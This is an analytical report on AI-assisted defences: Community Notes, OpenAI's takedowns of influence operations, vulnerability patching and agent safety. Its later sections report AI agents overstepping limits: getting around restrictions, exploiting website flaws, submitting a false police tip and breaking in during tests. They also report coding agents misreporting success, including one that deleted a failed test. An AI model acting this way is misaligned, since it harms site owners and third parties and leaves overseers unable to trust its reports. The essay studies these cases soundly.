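In the second comparison, the AI writer started late because it had to wait for readers to flag each post. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI note appeared. The typical AI note therefore received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and having fewer ratings lowered the AI notes' scores. The last comparison corrects for this by using only people who rated every note on a post. Few notes then had enough ratings to pass, and the difference between the shares of AI and human notes shown wasn't statistically significant, though the AI notes had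 slightly higher average scores.

Individual ratings favoured the AI notes more clearly. Politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was nearly as large among left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters. Raters often praised the AI notes' neutral language and sources. The advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

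These studies are good evidence that AI can write notes people accept, but they measured approval and didn't check whether each note was true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study, published before AI writers joined, in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid and vaccines were entirely accurate.

### Fewer reposts, but only after a delay

Notes make people less likely to share a post. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

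A note helps more the earlier it appears. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts, and 700 of them happen before X shows the note. Cutting the other 300 by 46% prevents 138 reposts, about 14% of the total.

AI hasn't made the raters faster. In R Street Institute's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Waiting for readers to flag a post also takes time. In June 2026, half the posts in the smallest AI feed were more than ten hours old when they arrived. In the largest feed, which X opens only to writers with a good record, the median age was about three hours.

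AI has had a clearer effect on the number of notes. By September 2026, X was showing 86% more notes a day than just before AI writers joined. Of the posts with a note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues conclude that AI mostly adds to human work, since volunteers who saw an AI note could still have written their own. But these figures can't rule out that some volunteers stopped writing because AI usually wrote a note first.

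### When the two sides never agree

Requiring agreement works badly for claims that divide people politically. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no notes on 93.1% of the false election claims it checked, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Some of the false posts came from Elon Musk, X's owner.

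Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, describes a typical failure in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). An influencer posted a screenshot of the Associated Press website while it was updating vote counts in California. Others, including Musk, spread the changing numbers as evidence of fraud in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the story, and people and AI programs wrote notes. No note won enough agreement for X to show it.

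A note may go unshown because too few people rated it, rather than because raters disagreed. The R Street Institute, a think tank, found that 88.8% of AI notes that got a verdict succeeded, while X showed 18.0% of all AI notes. Only about a fifth of AI notes therefore got a verdict, compared with about an eighth of human notes. The institute argues that X could nearly double the number of corrections people see by directing raters to notes by the most successful writers. That may be too optimistic, because some of the waiting notes have plenty of ratings but no agreement. In June 2026, 54% of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so a shortage of raters probably explains about half of the backlog.

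X could also lower its threshold, but then it would show more notes that only one side accepts. Those notes would be less likely to convince the people who believe the claim, and some would be wrong. The rule suits false claims about a vaccine or an old photograph better than a rumour about a close election.

AI doesn't solve the shortage of evidence on new rumours either. DiResta's AI writer often can't read the websites of state and local election officials, because many of them block automated visitors, so it can't use what the officials have published until a journalist reports it. Someone also has to find out what happened before any program can explain it. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that notes on known falsehoods are twice as likely as others to cite fact-checking sources. Meta has replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community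 Notes, so platforms may be weakening a source that note writers need.

### Flooding or influencing the raters

Critics worry that AI programs could write more notes than volunteers can rate. In four weeks of June 2026, X's Community Writer proposed notes on more than 37,000 posts, which is more than the 31,464 notes that all AI writers together had produced in the seven months to March.

So far the programs have used raters' time efficiently. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of the notes X showed but received only 22% of the ratings. Similarly, in earlier figures from the R Street Institute, volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note shown and 908 for every human note shown. The limits on submissions and the deletion of unpopular notes probably explain much of this efficiency, so it might not hold on a platform without such controls.

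More notes may still mean a lower success rate. X showed a Community Writer note on about 9% of the posts for which the program proposed one in June. That is half the rate R Street Institute found for AI notes up to March, although the two figures are based on different counts. Raters in the institute's data most often complained that an AI note was unnecessary.

There is less evidence on whether AI notes could mislead the raters. The Community Writer's developers trained it to write notes that volunteers will approve, which are not necessarily true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people often reward a chatbot that misleads them, so approval from both political sides is only a partial safeguard. A stronger test would have experts check a random sample of approved AI notes.

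Having one company do most of the AI writing is also a risk. DiResta found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X therefore writes about half the notes while also running the rating system, and its owner's posts may need correcting. X has published the writer's code, the rating algorithm and the ratings, and outside researchers have used the data. They could notice if notes began to favour one party, but they can't control how X trains the next version of Grok.

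People can also try to manipulate Community Notes without AI. The *AI Community Notes tracker* from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, links to the publication's report on a pro-Conservative influence operation inside the programme.

### The campaigns OpenAI found in October 2026

A Community Note can correct a false post but can't reveal who is secretly paying for a series of posts. AI developers can sometimes find this out, because propagandists enter drafts, translations and even internal reports into the developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

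The first came from Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators controlled a research organisation called the Social Research Center through an invented person, "Mia Clark". They hired researchers, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), they also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

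The second campaign came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few views or replies.

OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 according to how far they spread into public discussion. The table includes an earlier Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August, built around a fake research institute supposedly in Israel. The ratings for the Iranian campaign come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

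| Campaign | Main method | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Russian, Latin America | Research centre with real staff, fake documents | 5 |
| Iranian articles | Fake journalists writing for real outlets | 4 |
| Russian, fake institute in Israel | Copied research promoted on social media | Low 3 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of social media comments | 2 |

The Russian campaign in Latin America was the first level 5 campaign that OpenAI had reported disrupting. In one case, the operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI confirmed that the Peruvian and Polish press ran matching stories, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI doesn't accept their reports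 as proof of success.

Even a confirmed case of a campaign planting a story in the press is evidence only that the campaign reached readers. The AI persuasion experiments tested conversations, not planted articles, and DiResta writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that whether such campaigns change public opinion is still an open question.

AI wasn't the main reason these campaigns spread. OpenAI wrote that they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert campaigns over two and a half years, and those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a batch of AI-written posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none.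 The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the text.

Banning the accounts therefore removes a useful writing tool but leaves the network of staff, websites and editors in place. Exposing the campaign probably does more damage, because an editor who learns that a contributor is invented can stop publishing that contributor's articles.

### What a developer can't see

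OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. In the August case, it found the fake institute by following social media posts that ChatGPT had written. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company's models didn't generate the articles on the institute's website, and that 34 of the 36 articles it checked were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators' small use of ChatGPT exposed the larger campaign. If they had written those posts with another model, OpenAI might never have noticed it.

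The February report contains a clearer example. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI learned about those models only because the user brought the reports to ChatGPT.

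Other propagandists have relied less on commercial services. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found that a Russian network called CopyCop was probably writing articles with two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model, with the restrictions removed. The network ran the models itself, so no developer could read its requests or close its account. The version of Llama 3 it used is small, so a campaign like this doesn't need a model close to today's best open-weight models.

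OpenAI's count of 30 campaigns therefore can't show how common AI-assisted propaganda is, or whether it is declining. A fall in the number of bans could mean that fewer people were trying, or that more had switched to their own models.

Social networks can still find some of these campaigns, because they see the accounts that post the material. One of the journalists invented for the Iranian campaign, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelance writer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's information placed his account in Iran, and that X showed his account connecting through an app from West Asia. These clues don't depend on which model wrote the articles. But operators can hide their location, and neither network can see an article emailed to an editor.

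### Who reviews the company's decisions

OpenAI writes the rules it uses to ban propagandists, investigates the accounts, decides whether users broke the rules, and rates how important each campaign was. This gives a company with its own political interests a lot of power over political speech.

In June 2026, OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes them as attempts to interfere in American debates about AI. Some of the material concerned data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. The accounts may well have been deceptive, but OpenAI wants more data centres, so it isn't a neutral judge of campaigns against them.

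OpenAI's main defence is that it bans people for deception, whatever their opinions. It defines covert influence operations as attempts to manipulate the public while hiding who is behind them. Under that definition, an American who openly used ChatGPT to write against data centres would not be banned. The October cases fit the definition well, since the seven journalists and "Mia Clark" were all invented.

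Outsiders can check part of this evidence by reading the published articles and looking for the supposed authors, and NPR identified two of the places that carried the Iranian pieces. But Antoniuk notes that OpenAI didn't name the publications, and only the company can see the accounts' full histories. That makes its decisions harder to review than those of Community Notes, where anyone can download the ratings and rerun the algorithm.

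An independent reviewer with confidential access to a sample of bans could test whether OpenAI applies its definition equally to critics and supporters. The reviewer would also need to examine accounts that OpenAI investigated but did not ban, because a biased company could follow its definition in every ban and still overlook campaigns that suited it.

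## What the cases share and where they differ

In each of the seven practical cases, which range from a government competition to volunteers on a social network, people used AI against a particular threat. The column on misuse shows how easily an attacker could use the same tool to cause harm.

| Case | Threat | What the AI does | Slowest step | Who must act | Ease of misuse | Best measured result |
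|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Attackers exploit flaws in open-source code | Finds and repairs flaws | Checking patches | Maintainers | High: proof of a flaw can begin an exploit | 68% of planted flaws patched |
| Project Glasswing | Attackers get a model that is very good at hacking | Finds flaws and proves them with exploits | Checking reports, then installing patches | Software makers, maintainers, users | Very high | About 120% more flaws disclosed, by the main estimate |
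| Trusted access | Intruders attack banks, utilities and public bodies | Helps verified staff find flaws and study malicious software | Getting approval and skilled staff | AI developers and the defenders who apply | High, so developers vet users | Six flaws found in network equipment, all fixed |
| Hugging Face | An intruder is already inside the network | Analyses records of the break-in | Finding a model that will help | The organisation under attack | High: such models can also attack | Days of analysis done in hours |
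| DNA screening | Someone orders DNA for a redesigned toxin | Produces redesigned toxins to test the screening software | Getting every supplier to screen | DNA makers and their software suppliers | High for design tools, low for screening software | 97% of the likeliest designs detected |
| Chatbot conversations | People believe false claims | Answers each person's own reasons | Getting believers to talk | Chatbot operators and the believers | Very high: a new instruction is enough | Belief down by about a fifth |
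| Community Notes and account bans | False posts and covert propaganda | Drafts corrections | Getting opponents to agree on a note | Volunteers, social networks, AI developers | High: similar models write propaganda | 86% more notes shown a day |

The results can't be ranked because they measure different things. Most are counts of work that ought to reduce harm, such as flaws patched or notes shown. The chatbot experiments come closest to measuring the harm itself, since the false belief is what the researchers wanted to change, but most of them paid people to take part.

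### Faster searches, slower repairs

AI speeds up finding problems more than fixing them. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The productivity of the people who deal with those flaws has not risen as much. Most of the people who check and patch JavaScript software are unpaid, and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026 to give its volunteers a rest. It still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly total so far, according to Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*. No emergency interrupted the break, which is reassuring, but a break of about three weeks is little evidence of what would happen during a longer one.

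Checking and installing a patch usually take much longer than writing it, and an attacker can skip both. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists needed only 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Suppose a defender needs 20 days to find a flaw, 5 to write a patch, 25 to check it and 50 to get it installed, or 100 days in total. If an attacker starts on the same day and needs 20 days to find the flaw and another 20 to prepare a break-in, users are exposed for the last 60 days.

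| | Defender finishes | Attacker is ready | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 100 | Day 40 | 60 |
| AI makes finding, patch-writing and break-ins ten times faster | Day 77.5 | Day 4 | 73.5 |
| The same, with checking and installation twice as fast | Day 40 | Day 4 | 36 |

In the second row, AI speeds up both attackers and defenders tenfold, and users are worse off. The numbers are invented, and many real flaws never attract an attacker. But the example shows why a modest improvement in checking and installation can help users more than a much better bug-finder.

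In all seven cases, the slowest step depends largely on someone who doesn't run the AI. Maintainers have to accept a patch, raters have to agree on a note, and a conspiracy believer has to be willing to talk. The fastest repairs came from organisations that controlled the whole process, as Mozilla does with Firefox.

Some cases don't fit the pattern well. Developers fixed the DNA screening software without much trouble. The remaining gap exists because some suppliers choose not to screen, which is a problem more for lawmakers than for engineers. A chatbot has no separate repair stage, because it learns a person's reasons and answers them in the same eight-minute conversation. Glasswing's large software makers were disclosing many more flaws, but they were no slower to fix the ones outsiders reported. At Hugging Face, the safeguards on commercial models caused the delay.

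The misuse column doesn't show that some models may be easier to restrict to defensive use than others. Telling a chatbot to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at debunking them. It is hard to think of a similar instruction for a bug-finding model, because attackers and defenders both want an accurate description of the flaw. Software defenders therefore have to rely on finding flaws first and fixing them before attackers exploit them.

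### The four differences in practice

In the hospital example at the start, general precautions differed from threat-specific defences in whom they protect, who has to act, how people measure success and what happens if nobody foresaw the threat. The cases only partly support this distinction.

Some threat-specific defences protect nearly as many people as a safeguard inside a model would. For example, a DNA maker that refuses a dangerous order protects people who will never buy DNA. OpenAI's bans on propagandists also address a specific threat, but they stop only people who use OpenAI's models, a weakness usually found in general precautions.

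The cases also differ in how many organisations have to act. Thousands of hospitals must install their own patches, but only a handful of companies write DNA screening software, and X alone runs the rating system for Community Notes. Threat-specific defence is easiest to organise where a few organisations control a step that every attacker must go through.

Measurement has been the biggest disappointment. Threat-specific defences were supposed to have more direct measures than general AI safety, such as the number of days a hospital goes without its records. Only Poland's response team came close, when it confirmed that the fixes for MikroTik's equipment stopped attacks it had seen. Elsewhere people have counted whatever was easy to count, which can affect a programme's reputation. For example, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported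 the 217 fixes in VulnCheck's tally, which leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products.

Threat-specific defences sometimes worked against threats that nobody had foreseen. Hugging Face didn't expect agents from another company's test to break in, but its monitoring looked for any unusual activity and caught them. But defences that check for known dangers depend on people to keep thinking of new ones. Some DNA screening software missed many AI-designed toxins until Microsoft's researchers thought of testing for them.

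### Where precautions on the models helped

Project Glasswing depended heavily on a general precaution, withholding the model from the public. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the partners would have had no head start. The benefit of withholding a model is temporary. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. In Glasswing's case, the gap in exploit writing lasted about five months, but the patches that users installed in that time still protect them.

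The trusted access programmes combined two precautions, vetting defenders and blocking risky requests from everyone else. Without the blocking, vetting would have given defenders no extra access. To expose influence campaigns, OpenAI relied on a third precaution, monitoring how people used its models.

Other defences worked without any of this. DNA makers screen a sequence the same way whichever program designed it, and volunteers on X rate a note on a false post whether a person or a model wrote the post. The AI Cyber Challenge's teams released their systems publicly. Since attackers will have good tools too, the teams aim to leave fewer flaws for them to find. Hugging Face's investigators made progress only after they switched to a model they could run themselves.

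Precautions do less damage to defenders when they are visible. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 shows a notice when it passes a cybersecurity or biology request to a weaker model, so a hospital engineer knows to apply for more access or try another tool. Fortune (2026) reports that at launch the model also responded less effectively to certain other requests, with no notice to the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. If a developer treated security requests the same way, an engineer might conclude that a program had no serious flaws when the restricted model had missed them.

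### A defensive agent must be trustworthy too

An AI agent that protects a hospital may need to read staff email, watch the network and change the records software, which is the same access an intruder would want. If the agent ignores its limits, it can cause the kind of harm that the hospital installed it to prevent, so defending against specific threats also depends on general safety work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The company describes cases in which Claude, its family of models, did things nobody had asked for on real websites. In some, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data that required payment or a digital key. In others, it submitted a sensitive form or used link-shortening services to avoid limits on what it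 could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. On 18 July, Anthropic had the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form suggesting it might have information about one of them. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never passed it on.

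An ordinary spam filter, presumably meant for human nuisances, limited the effects of a failure in the model's training. Nobody had planned for the two approaches to protect each other this way. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world effects, and it is changing its training to make such cases less likely.

None of these agents was defending a computer network, so the report is only indirect evidence about defensive agents. But persistence helps an agent find flaws, and developers may find it hard to encourage persistence in that work while discouraging it elsewhere. For example, a hospital agent told to fix every serious flaw by Friday might run into a rule against restarting equipment on a ward, and staff would need it to stop and ask them.

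Anthropic considers the October cases much less serious than its models' break-ins during earlier security tests. In those tests, the models ran without their normal cyber safeguards, and in one case an outside company's test environment wrongly allowed internet access, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model wasn't in a simulation. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

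Even when they misbehaved, the models never departed from the exercise they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for defenders than for other users, because security teams do ask models to carry out attacks when testing their own systems. OpenAI offers its most permissive level of access partly for such tests.

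A defensive agent can also do harm by giving a false report. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. If a hospital's supplier ran 500 repair sessions and the same rate applied, about ten would end with a seriously misleading report, and staff who trusted those reports might stop looking for flaws that were still there.

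Attackers could also try to turn the agent against its owner through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Casper and Mindermann list this among the problems that need more research. A defensive agent is unusually exposed because its job is to read suspicious emails and files.

Casper and Mindermann's companion report gives ten principles for managing agents. One is least privilege, giving an agent only the access its task requires. Others include keeping auditable records, making sure people can interrupt the agent, and keeping humans in charge of it. A hospital could let an agent read network records but require staff to approve any change to a working system, which makes the agent safer but slower. If an attack might spread in minutes, the hospital could let the agent disconnect an infected computer without approval, since staff can easily reconnect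 it, but still require approval for a patch.

Developers don't yet trust their agents with unrestricted access. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, that Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control and monitor the agents. According to the article, Anthropic also said that alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. A company can pause an experiment, but a hospital that relies on an agent for its defence would need a replacement before it could switch the agent off.

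Developers increasingly use a second AI system to watch the first. Casper and Mindermann warn that the people in charge may then struggle to understand or verify the oversight system. The hospital would also have to trust two systems instead of one, and if both came from the same developer, they might share weaknesses.

### Harms outside the table

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Every threat in the table except the agents that broke into Hugging Face is a case of malicious use.

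Improving any of the seven defences would not help someone whose chatbot keeps agreeing with harmful beliefs about their own life. Casper and Mindermann treat this as a consumer safety problem, and want developers to screen for it before release and monitor for it afterwards. The defences also would not help a worker who loses a job to AI, or a society in which people gradually leave important decisions to machines, because none of these harms has an attacker to stop. The superintelligence that Buterin's critics fear might also be able to defeat the defences or take them over.

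General precautions don't cover all of these harms either. Alignment training might stop a chatbot from flattering a vulnerable user, but it wouldn't save the worker's job, because even a perfectly obedient model can replace people. A pause in development would delay that harm, but people would still have to decide who should bear it.

Many named threats would also remain even with strict precautions on new models. Medusa could still attack a hospital through an old software flaw, with or without AI. The Russian network CopyCop could keep writing articles with the modified Llama models on its own computers. A careless DNA maker could still fill a dangerous order, and people who already believe a conspiracy theory would still believe it. Even if all AI development stopped tomorrow, everyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

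### Whether the two approaches compete

The approaches can conflict in daily operation, as they did when the US government's June order cut defenders off from Mythos 5. It is less clear that they compete for money, attention or political support.

Skilled staff are limited, so some competition for them seems unavoidable. According to Axios, Anthropic moved some teams to security work after the incidents in its security tests, and they had to meet set criteria before returning to their usual jobs. But those teams were securing the company's own systems, which both approaches need. The same article says OpenAI and Anthropic are giving selected partners early access and slowing or pausing some training and releases, but that "neither is stopping". At these companies, both kinds of safety work probably compete mainly with work on the next model.

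Casper and Mindermann offer some evidence of cooperation. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Its earlier edition covered assessing risk, developing safe systems, and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its cybersecurity priorities include harder tests of what models can do for attackers and faster patching of critical infrastructure.

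A government has to choose among measures that a research agenda can recommend all at once, though. Commey's formula for head starts gives a rough estimate of how much each choice would help. A longer delay before public release is a general precaution, while helping defenders work faster is specific to the threat. The table shows the chance that a defender is protected before an attacker gets a comparable model, assuming that this takes attackers 13 months on average.

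| Defender's average time to deploy protection | Head start of 5 months | Head start of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 29% | 44% |
| 5 months | 55% | 70% |

The longer delay adds 15 percentage points whether the defender is slow or fast, and faster work adds 26 points with either head start. With these numbers, each measure helps even when the other is in place, so a government could begin with whichever costs less per point. This result depends on the values chosen. Extending an already very long head start would add almost nothing, and if defenders did no work at all, a delay would only postpone the harm.

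Competition for political support could do the most damage. A company might point to its defensive programme as a reason to release a dangerous model sooner, or a government might restrict a few models and feel that it had dealt with the problem. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the second possibility. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public two months after starting Glasswing, when maintainers had patched very few of the flaws it had reported. That doesn't prove Glasswing hastened the release, and Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked.

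Support for one approach can also help the other. Two members of Congress used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for government power to shut down models, while OpenAI used the same incident to argue for stronger defences everywhere. The heads of leading AI companies supported compulsory DNA screening, which would cost them little. Accepting expensive limits on their own models would be a harder test of their support for safety measures. Casper and Mindermann say that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them.
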